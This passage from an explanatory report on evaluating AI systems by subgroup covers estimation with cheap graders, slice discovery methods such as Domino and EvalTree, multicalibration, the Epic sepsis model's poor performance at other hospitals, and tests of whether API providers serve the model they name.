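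The gain in precision depends on how often the graders disagree. If the cheap grader passed seven conversations that staff failed and failed one that staff passed, the standard error is 5.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the staff grades alone. Without the cheap grader, the shop would have needed about 69 staff grades for the same precision. If the graders disagreed often enough, the cheap grader would make the estimate worse.

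A tuned version prevents most of that harm by multiplying the adjustment by a factor estimated from the data. In this example, the full adjustment from the cheap grader would lower the staff's 72% by 4 points, and the best factor is about 0.7, so the tuned estimate is 69%. If the cheap grades were unrelated to the human ones, the factor would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near 72%.

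Kawano and colleagues applied Fay–Herriot shrinkage to the tuned estimates. They also tried a version for groups that belong to larger categories, in which each group's estimate borrows most from groups in the same category. They tested both on two datasets for which every true grade was known, so they could draw small samples and check the estimates against the truth.

The first dataset contained the answers of Microsoft's model phi-4 to 9,324 questions of 34 types, taken from five benchmarks. The researchers drew 10% of the questions 100 times, with about 27 questions per type in each draw. Instead of a cheap grader, they used information from older models. One version used the answers of one model specialised in mathematics, and another used the share of about 2,200 older models that had answered each question correctly.

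| Method | Typical error using one older model's answers (points) | Typical error using the share of older models correct (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, not tuned | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned, with shrinkage | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Tuned, with shrinkage and categories | 7.2 | 5.9 |

With the better source of outside information, the full method cut the typical error by 28%. Without outside information, shrinking the direct estimates toward a single common value lowered it only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from information that predicted which question types would be hard for phi-4. Different questions might be hard for a newer model, which would make the gain smaller.

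The second dataset, PRISM, contained 68,371 responses from 21 language models, each rated from 1 to 100 by the user. Dividing each model's responses by three types of conversation gave 63 groups. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, predicted every rating from the conversation, which cost about six dollars. With 10% of the ratings, the direct estimate had a typical error of 2.5 points. The best method that added only these predictions reduced the error to 1.9 points. Also using facts about each response, such as its length, reduced it to 1.5 points, 39% below the direct estimate.

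Another of those facts was whether the user had preferred the response to the alternatives. Users rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, so this preference strongly predicted the rating. Most deployed assistants show one response at a time, so their operators would not have this information. The gain of about 22% from the predictions alone is probably a better guide to what they can expect.

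In both datasets, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 93% and 96% of the time, averaged over groups. With 34 groups, that average could be 94% even if the intervals for one group never contained the true value, as long as those for the other groups did so about 97% of the time. The intervals also apply only to the questions or conversations in the dataset, not to future ones.

The best method differed between the datasets, so a tester has to choose one without knowing the true values. Kawano and colleagues split the sample into five parts, fit each method to four of them, and compare its estimates with direct estimates from the fifth. A simple comparison exaggerates the error because the direct estimates are noisy. On PRISM, it made the chosen method's error appear four times as large as it was. After the researchers subtracted an estimate of that noise, the reported error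 was 7% too high.

### What a biased sample does

All of these calculations assume a probability sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection above zero. The chances need not be equal. To get more data on a small group with little extra grading, a shop could have staff grade one in 10 Polish conversations and one in 100 English ones, then give each English conversation ten times the weight of a Polish one when calculating an overall average.

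People often review a conversation because a customer complained or a program flagged it. To test the effect of this kind of selection, Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as those they had chosen, and analysed the samples as if they were random. The estimates were too low, and larger samples did not make them more accurate. The 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

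Larger samples don't help because they narrow the interval without moving it toward the true mean. If users had chosen exactly half of the responses, the averages above would give a true mean rating of 67.9, but a sample like this would average about 63.8 whether it contained a thousand ratings or a million.

A cheap grader doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5 nano's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, while the users' ratings differed by about 28. A sample with too many rejected responses makes the grader look more generous than it is, so the correction lowers the estimate too far. The tester can't discover this from the graded conversations alone. A small random sample is safer for estimating performance than a large collection of complaints, although complaints are still a good way to find out what kinds of failure occur.

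### Why a gap does not show its cause

Even a precise estimate of a gap between groups doesn't explain the gap. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's first report of results by group, that programs missed true matches more often in photos of Asian people than in photos of Black or white people. But they noted that the time between the two photos in each pair also differed between groups, and that this might explain the gap.

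Evaluators can rule out such explanations by keeping other conditions the same. In a study of speech recognition, researchers had Black and white speakers say the same words, so the higher error rates for Black speakers probably came from the part of each system that processes sound, not the part that predicts which words go together. But holding conditions constant can also hide part of a gap. Poor lighting makes it harder for programs to detect faces, especially those of people with darker skin, and a test in good light would miss that effect. Barocas and colleagues recommend testing across a range of conditions where possible. They consider most well-known evaluations by group exploratory, because the evaluators did not account for everything else that could affect performance.

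A performance gap between groups can also appear when a system makes the best possible use of its information. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain why this happens when groups differ in their circumstances. Suppose a hospital's patients have either a 5% or a 40% risk of readmission. The most accurate prediction based on this information is "will not return" for every patient, which is right for 95% of the low-risk patients and 60% of the high-risk ones. If 80% of one group and 40% of another are low-risk, the prediction is right for 88% of the first group and 74% of the second. The gap is 14 points, even though patients with the same risk get the same prediction.

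The tester can check for this by reweighting the second group to have the same mix of risks as the first. Accuracy on the second group then rises to 88% and the gap disappears. If a gap remained, the groups would differ in some other way. For example, patients with the same medical record might be at higher risk in one group because of a cause missing from the record, such as whether they can get to a pharmacy. A system that also used group membership could then predict better.

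A gap explained in this way can still be harmful, because the hospital's predictions are still wrong for about a quarter of the second group. Those patients may also be at higher risk because of poverty or poor access to care, and adjusting for risk removes the effect of those conditions from the comparison. Equal accuracy would not show that the system was fair either, since the hospital could achieve it by making worse predictions for the first group. Pfohl and colleagues argue that fairness depends on how people use the predictions and what happens to patients as a result. They recommend that testers report adjusted figures alongside the ordinary ones and state what they assume about the causes.

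Those assumptions matter most when the data omit some people for reasons related to both their group and their outcome. Suppose the hospital loses track of patients who go to another hospital when they fall ill again, and drops them from its records. If this happens mostly to rural patients, the remaining records will make rural patients look healthier than they are. A system trained on those records will underestimate their risk, and a test on the same records will make its forecasts look accurate. To find the error, the hospital would need to know that patients were missing and why, which the records don't contain.

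## How are failing subgroups found when nobody has named them?

An evaluation can overlook a failing group because nobody labelled it, just as it can when the group's patients are missing from the data. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a model trained to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87, so it usually ranked an X-ray with the condition above one without it. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

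About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected those cases. The model had probably learned to look for the drain. Patients without a drain have not yet had treatment, and for them a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

Hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several kinds of case and a model does badly on one of them. In one test, a model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Because there were only 38 subtle fractures, the 95% interval for the 90.0% figure runs from about 76% to 96%.

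Researchers found the hip result by listing kinds of fracture and labelling each case, which covers only the kinds somebody thinks of. They found the drain result by reviewing the model's errors, which depends on what the reviewer notices. Both methods take a lot of a specialist's time, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

### Combinations of recorded attributes

The simplest automated search uses attributes that the tester already has. Suppose the online shop records ten yes-or-no facts about each request, such as whether it came through the app and whether it mentions a refund. For each fact, a group can include only the requests marked "yes", only those marked "no", or both. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups, including the one that contains all the requests.

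A program can start with the 20 groups defined by one fact, calculate the success rate in each, then move on to the 180 groups defined by two facts, and so on. Adding a fact never makes a group larger, so the program can stop adding facts to a group once it has too few requests. If the shop has 5,000 requests and each fact splits them evenly and independently, a group defined by six facts has about 78 requests and one defined by seven has about 39. A minimum of 50 requests per group would still leave about 26,000 groups.

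When the data have no useful attributes, software can add them. *HiBug2* (2025) defines groups of images by combinations of tags, such as a white object in a sitting pose. But a search over attributes can find only groups that those attributes describe. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have on record.

### Clustering

Clustering can find failing subgroups without a list of attributes. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, before giving an answer. A clustering program groups images with similar representations. The tester then compares the clusters' error rates and asks a specialist what the images in the worst clusters have in common.

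Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this method on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the pattern. The method failed on X-rays of arms and legs. Metal implants, which made an abnormal X-ray easier to recognise, appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

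One likely reason for such failures is that a network learns to discard details that don't help with its task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this makes faults caused by how an image was taken hard to find in the network's representation.

Finding such groups, or "slices", automatically is usually called slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate model that converts both images and text into comparable lists of numbers. Domino clusters items by these numbers, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions, so that each cluster contains similar items with similar errors. To describe each cluster, it then looks for a phrase whose numbers match the cluster's.

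To measure how often this works, the researchers built 1,235 test cases from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had a known weak group, which they created by making a kind of item rare, linking it to something irrelevant, or giving it many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the weak groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. Domino produced the exact name of the group in 35% of cases.

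Even these figures may be too high, because they depend on the ten items that best fit a discovered group. If enough of the ten belong to the planted group, the method is counted as finding that group, even if it missed most of the other members. A fairer score is hard to define because, as *GH-ESD* (2025) notes, a method may split one true group into several or merge several into one. The share it appears to recover then depends on the rule for matching discovered groups to true ones.

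Later methods do better in their developers' own tests. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 public test cases, and its new method usually came first, followed by Domino. *HiBug2* says there is no standard test and that researchers often make limited comparisons on datasets they built themselves.

### Descriptions in words

For language models, the search can start from a written description of what each item requires. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this in four steps:

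1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each item tests.
2. Another program converts the descriptions into embeddings.
3. A clustering program divides the items into groups, divides those groups again, and continues down to single items, which produces a tree.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions below it.

The program then works down the tree, testing whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if the larger groups inside it are also weak. Otherwise it looks further down, so it doesn't report "algebra" when only abstract algebra is weak. On MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that use trigonometry.

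Nobody knows all the weaknesses of a language model, so Zeng and colleagues invented a model with ten weaknesses. It had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary MATH problem and a 14% chance if the problem involved one of its weaknesses. They then used each method to list ten weaknesses.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% |
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% |
| QualEval | 35% | nearly 100% |

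Precision is the average share of the problems under each reported weakness that belonged to a planted one. Recall is the average share of the problems under each planted weakness that the method's list covered. The two rival methods covered almost everything by listing broad areas such as "solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations". EvalTree was more specific, but almost three in ten of the problems it listed had no planted weakness. Real weaknesses may be harder to find, since a fall from 70% to 14% is much larger than the gap between GPT-4o mini's two scores. When the planted falls were milder, EvalTree also did better than its rivals for most list lengths.

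EvalTree builds its tree from the wording of the skill descriptions and uses the results only after the tree is finished. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the results to choose how to divide the items. A language model reads the questions and reference answers and proposes several ways to group the items. The program keeps the grouping that makes each model's results most uniform within groups and separates the models most clearly, with a penalty for very small groups. It then divides each group in the same way.

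Anyone using these methods has to decide how small the groups should be. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) clustered the prompts behind 135,634 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), trying between 100 and 600 clusters. More clusters gave more specific topics but wider confidence intervals, which made it harder to tell models apart. They settled on 400, or about 340 votes per cluster.

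### Auditing a whole family of groups

Slice discovery gives a list of suspicious groups but no assurance about the rest. A subgroup audit chooses a family of groups in advance and checks whether any group in it has a large gap. Checking one attribute at a time is not enough. Suppose the shop gets equal numbers of requests in each of these four cells:

| | App | Website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 95% | 65% |
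| Spanish | 65% | 95% |

The success rate is 80% in both languages and 80% on both channels, but Spanish speakers who use the app fail to get a correct answer about a third of the time. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues called this kind of pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). Their condition requires that for every group g in the family,

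(share of people in g) × (gap between g and the overall rate) ≤ γ,

where γ is the tolerance. They applied it to the rates of positive decisions and false positives, but it works for success rates too. In the table, each cell has a share of 25% and a gap of 15 points, which gives 3.75 points. A tolerance of one point would flag it.

Multiplying the gap by the group's share of requests keeps the audit from flagging groups too small to measure, but leaves those groups with little protection. If the assistant failed on every request from a group that made up 1% of the total, the gap would be 80 points but the product would be only 0.8, so the audit would pass the assistant.

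Kearns and colleagues allow families of groups too large to list, such as every group that a weighted sum of attributes can define. The auditor has to train a second program to find the worst group. They proved that finding that group is as hard as a well-known learning problem with no efficient general solution, even for some simple families. In practice, ordinary learning programs often find failing groups, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists.

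The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound in statistics, every one of N groups fixed in advance will have a measured success rate within 5 points of the true one, with 95% probability, if each has at least

ln(2N/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

randomly sampled members. This is about 740 for one group and 2,900 for all 59,049 groups. The bound is cautious, so fewer would often do. The difficulty is that each group needs that many members. For a group that makes up 1% of requests, 2,900 members means about 290,000 requests in all.

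### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies the same idea to forecasts. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Multicalibration* (2018). A forecaster is multicalibrated for a family of groups if, within every group and at every forecast level, its probabilities approximately match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, the assistant should succeed on about 80% of the Polish requests that receive a forecast of 80%.

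In the earlier hospital example, one forecaster gave every patient over 70 a 30% risk of readmission and everyone else 10%. Suppose the family contains the two age groups, people who live alone and people who live with others. The program checks patients who live alone and have a forecast of 30%. These are the 250 patients over 70 who live alone, including Ana, and 44% of them were readmitted. The program raises their forecast to 44%, which fixes the error that the earlier comparison of two forecasters missed. After three more corrections, the forecasts match the observed rates in all four combinations of age and household.

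The guarantee covers only groups in the family. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients went home on a Sunday, 25 from each of the four combinations, and the corrected forecasts predict 20 readmissions among them. If 40 of the 100 were readmitted, every check by age and household would still succeed. Adding Sunday discharges to the family would expose the error, but somebody has to think of that group or use a family rich enough to include it. The guarantee is also approximate, and it is weakest for groups with few members at a given forecast level.

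A multicalibrated assessor would give the shop more trustworthy forecasts of the assistant's success on Spanish requests, so staff could handle the risky ones, but the assistant's Spanish would not improve.

### Bad groups that are only bad luck

Searching through thousands of groups produces many more false alarms than breaking results down into 20. If the shop's assistant were equally good in all 26,000 groups from the earlier search, testing each at the 5% level would still flag up to about 1,300 of them.

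Suppose instead that there are 1,000 groups with 50 requests each. The assistant's true success rate is 92% in 990 of them and 70% in the other ten. The tester flags any group with at least eight failures. This flags a group with a 92% success rate about 4.4% of the time and a group with a 70% success rate more than 99% of the time. The tester then collects 50 new requests for each flagged group and applies the same rule.

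| | Harmless groups | Failing groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 990 | 10 |
| Flagged in the first round | about 43 | about 10 |
| Flagged again on new requests | about 2 | about 10 |

About four in five of the groups flagged after the first round are false alarms, compared with about one in six after the second. The first round also makes the false alarms look serious, because the 43 harmless groups would have an average success rate of about 83% on the requests that got them flagged and about 92% on new ones. A tester should therefore report the success rate on the new requests rather than the original ones.

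If all the groups exist before the test, a correction for the number of comparisons, like the one Xu and Wu used, can also limit false alarms. A second round needs new requests only for the 53 flagged groups, or 2,650 instead of 50,000. It becomes necessary when a program has used the errors to draw the groups, because there is then no clear number of comparisons to correct for. For example, the group "requests that the assistant got wrong" has a success rate of 0% in any test, and a flexible enough program can find a boundary that looks more meaningful around the same failures.

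The new data must come from items that haven't been tested before. Running the same 50 requests again would show whether the assistant reliably fails on them, but they may happen to be hard requests from a group it otherwise handles well. The tester also has to decide which new items belong to the group without looking at the assistant's results on them. If the tester keeps revising the groups after seeing the second set, that set no longer counts as new data.

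Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct their tests for the number of groups, and suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold. But they checked on separate items that accuracy in the weak groups was generally below the threshold. AI Evaluation Digest describes a preprint with a stricter rule. The preprint's method describes in plain English how editing or further training changes a model, and reports a difference only if it is confirmed on new examples.

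Chen and colleagues took 3,000 items from each of four benchmarks, built their trees on half of them and checked the trees on the other half. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each model and benchmark, they ranked the weak groups by severity on each half and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same. TIDE's correlations ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, while EvalTree's ranged from −0.87 to 1.00. On the second half, accuracy in TIDE's weak groups was between 1.4 and 37.9 points below the model's overall score. TIDE's drop was the largest of any method in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

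These results from the method's own developers are encouraging, but the correlations are weaker evidence than the size of the drop on fresh items. If there are only four weak groups, a random order gives a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. When the researchers chose among the proposed divisions at random, the correlation was still 0.93, but the weak groups were only 1.5 points below the overall score, compared with 13.6 for the full method.

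Their comparisons of individual models are weaker still. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored within a point of each other on MMLU-Pro. The largest gap in any group was in anatomy, where they scored 61.9% and 81.0%. The smallest group that could give those percentages has 21 questions, of which the models would have answered 13 and 17 correctly. In a group that small, a four-question difference could easily be chance, even before allowing for it being the largest of many gaps.

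Fresh data also won't correct a faulty grader. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for failures by generating new test questions, warns that ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers can look like failures of the model. Zeng and colleagues found a group of Chatbot Arena prompts about sensitive subjects on which much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Many of the prompts were toxic requests. When only one of the two answers to a prompt in this group was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time, so GPT-4 lost votes for refusing. More votes from the same users would have confirmed the low ranking, so finding out what it meant required reading the prompts.

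### Does a failing group need a name?

Eyuboglu and colleagues count a group as a discovery only if it matches a concept that an expert would recognise. This makes groups easier to check, but the 36% recovery rate applies only to groups that people could already name, and a real weakness that nobody had a word for would not count even if a method found it.

Some uses of a subgroup don't require a name for it. To send risky requests to staff, the shop needs a rule that assigns each new request to a group before the assistant answers it. A cluster can provide that rule even if nobody can say what its members have in common. Multicalibration can also correct forecasts for groups defined by a formula that means nothing to a reader.

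Naming a subgroup matters more when someone has to judge how serious a failure is, because the size of a performance gap doesn't show whether it is dangerous. In the arm and leg X-rays, the AUROC was 0.76 for worn joints and 0.91 overall, a larger gap than the one for undrained collapsed lungs. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought it unlikely to matter clinically, because worn joints are rarely an important or unexpected finding.

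Naming a failing subgroup can also help developers fix it. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree's descriptions to generate 128 training examples for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, a gain about two and a half times as large as that from the same number of general mathematics examples.

But the name given to a failing subgroup can be wrong. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that most methods get their descriptions from an outside language model, which has no access to the reasons for the tested model's errors. Their method works on models that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin", and then answer using only those predictions. Changing one concept at a time shows which ones caused an error. Ordinary language models are not built this way, so testers have to check whether a description predicts new failures.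 They can ask someone who hasn't seen the original failures to pick cases that match the description from fresh data. If the model's success rate on those cases is also low, the description is good enough to warn users, even if it doesn't identify the cause.

Fixing the fault may still require knowing its cause, and several named groups can fail for the same reason. *HiBug2* reports an experiment in which fixing a model's errors on one group of images also improved its performance on other failing groups that shared a tag with it. A developer with a list of 40 weak groups may therefore have far fewer than 40 faults to fix.

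## Does a result from one deployment hold in another?

A list of weak groups, like a test score, describes one deployment. If the shop's owner opens a second site and installs the same assistant, the assistant's success rate may change because the customers bring different cases, the instructions and tools around the model differ, or another company's servers run what are supposed to be the same weights. A tester can separate these effects by changing one factor at a time.

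| What differs | Example at the second site | Comparison that isolates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users and cases | More requests about bulky goods | Same configuration, requests from each site |
| Instructions, tools and settings | A new limit on the length of answers | Same items and servers, old and new instructions |
| Serving | A cheaper host that rounds the weights | Same items and instructions, both hosts |

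### Reweighting to a new mix of users

If only the mix of users changes, a tester can forecast the new score by reweighting the subgroup results, without running the assistant again. The earlier forecast for a branch with more Spanish-speaking customers used this method.

| | Share, first site | Success, first site | Share, furniture site | Success, furniture site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
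| Delivery questions | 80% | 95% | 50% | 93% |
| Returns | 20% | 75% | 50% | 55% |

The assistant scores 91% at the first site. Reweighting gives a forecast of 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85% for the furniture site, but the actual score there is 74%. With w for a subgroup's share, p for its success rate, and a prime (′) for the new site, the change is

new score − old score = Σ(w′ − w)p + Σw′(p′ − p).

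The first sum, −6 points, is the effect of the new mix. The second, −11 points, is the effect of changes within the subgroups, which reweighting leaves out. The forecast's margin of error doesn't account for these changes either, because it allows only for sampling noise at the first site. With 1,000 graded requests from that site, the margin would be about 3 points.

Finer subgroups sometimes solve the problem. Perhaps the assistant handles 80% of small-parcel returns and 55% of bulky returns at either site, and one return in five at the first site is bulky. A tester who had separated the two kinds would have forecast 75% for the furniture site, very close to the actual rate. But bulky returns make up only 4% of requests at the first site, so a sample of 1,000 requests would include about 40, and their success rate would have a margin of error of 15 points. If a kind of request never occurs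 at the first site, such as a question about assembly, there is no success rate to reweight. Grading 200 requests from the furniture site would give a margin of about 6 points, small enough to show that the 85% forecast was too high.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

A well-known example of a result that didn't carry over involves a program that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sold the program to hospitals and reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the program raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67%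 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Part of the gap may come from how each group defined success. When Wong and colleagues asked whether sepsis would begin within a fixed period of 4 to 24 hours, instead of at any time during the hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76.

The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common sepsis is. In Michigan, the program raised an alert for 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of those without. About 7% of patients there developed sepsis, and 12% of alerts were correct. If both alert rates stayed the same in a hospital where only 2% of patients developed sepsis, 4% of alerts would be correct. Reweighting handles this kind of change well, as long as the two rates stay the same.

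Later evidence suggests that results from one deployment often don't hold in another. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues found that the program's ability to rank patients by risk varied between hospitals. It tended to be worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. Results can also change within a hospital over time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. This increase alone doesn't show that the program had become less accurate, since some of those patients may have been at higher risk,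 but it did leave staff with more alerts to deal with.

These studies are now mainly of historical interest as evaluations of Epic's program. In 2022, *STAT News* reported that the company had overhauled the program and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Testing again at every site

A good result at one outside hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at the next, or at the same hospital two years later. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals.

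The main objection to testing a program at each hospital is the time and work it takes. To estimate the share of sepsis cases the program catches, to within 5 percentage points, a hospital would need about 340 cases if the true share were near Michigan's 33%. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, it would have to review about 5,000 stays to determine which patients had sepsis. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year would need more than a year and a half to collect the data for one test, and by then its patients or software might have changed.

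In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues reported that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have done so, so requiring every hospital to pay for its own tests would burden the poorest ones most. Shrinkage, described earlier, could reduce the cost if hospitals pooled their results, but it might hide a failure at an unusual hospital, just as it can hide a failing subgroup.

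### New instructions around the same model

A company can alter how an assistant performs without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding assistant in spring 2026. Each affected a different set of users at a different time, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company found no fault in its API, which other companies' programs use to access the models.

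On 4 March, the company lowered the default setting for how long the models reason before they answer. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It reversed the change on 7 April.

A change introduced on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so the assistant had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, partly because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the fault in most sessions that staff tried. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that starts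 every item in a fresh session could not have found it.

On 16 April, the company told the assistant to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the limits on 20 April. A drop of that size is easy to miss, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores can differ by as much between runs of the same configuration.

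Users had noticed the decline before the company could explain it. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had shifted from studying the code before editing it to editing first. Her records came from real work, including the long sessions that the tests lacked. But an audit like this can't separate the effects of changes in the software from those of changes in the tasks people brought, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported.

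### Does the provider run the model it names?

Many companies sell access to the same open models, whose weights anyone can download. A buyer usually can't see whether a provider has rounded the weights or trained the model further. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to check using only the model's answers.

The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a reference copy, then calculates

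distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets.

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same character or token. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 12% of positions, two of the provider's answers at 15%, and one answer from each set at 12%. The distance would then be 0.12 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.03. To check whether chance could explain such a distance, the tester repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference copy alone and measures the distance between them.

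In trials with known changes, such as rounded weights or hidden marks in the text, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% with 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model, and the sample covered nine providers and four of Meta's Llama models. The researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and report that no provider saw the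 results before publication.

A flagged endpoint's answers are different but not necessarily worse. On a coding test, the distance between endpoints' outputs explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. But the outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. A benchmark score measured through that endpoint would have been weak evidence of how the model Meta released performs.

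This approach has a weakness, because honest providers also serve the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by setting its threshold using a range of legitimate configurations and looking for individual answers that would be unusual under all of them. On 26 endpoints serving the model they claimed to serve, its false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a provider replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A flag from this method justifies a closer look, but an auditor who checked 100 honest endpoints could still wrongly flag up to about seven.

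Detecting rounded weights depends heavily on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a small model. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, a single answer from the 4-bit version gave it away 42% of the time. If ε is the share of requests that go to the altered version and q is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, the number of requests needed to keep the chance of missing every such answer below δ is about

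m = ln(1/δ)/(εq).

With ε at 10%, q at 42% and δ at 5%, the auditor needs about 72 requests. When the prompt left little room for variation, q was only 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%, so sending more requests would have helped little.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method that needs only one answer per prompt and works on ordinary questions, so a provider is less able to recognise the audit and behave well only while it lasts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science tests. According to the study, passing doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the prompts used. A buyer can at least use prompts from its own work, which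 also shows whether any difference matters to that work.

### Serving faults that reached only some users

Even a model's own developer may not serve it consistently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how faults in the company's servers degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, the company's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The share was much lower for customers who used the model through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

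Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers exposed this fault when they removed an older workaround that had hidden it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

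The share of requests affected understates how many people the routing fault reached. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message after only 45 requests. The actual errors clustered by user, because the software tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

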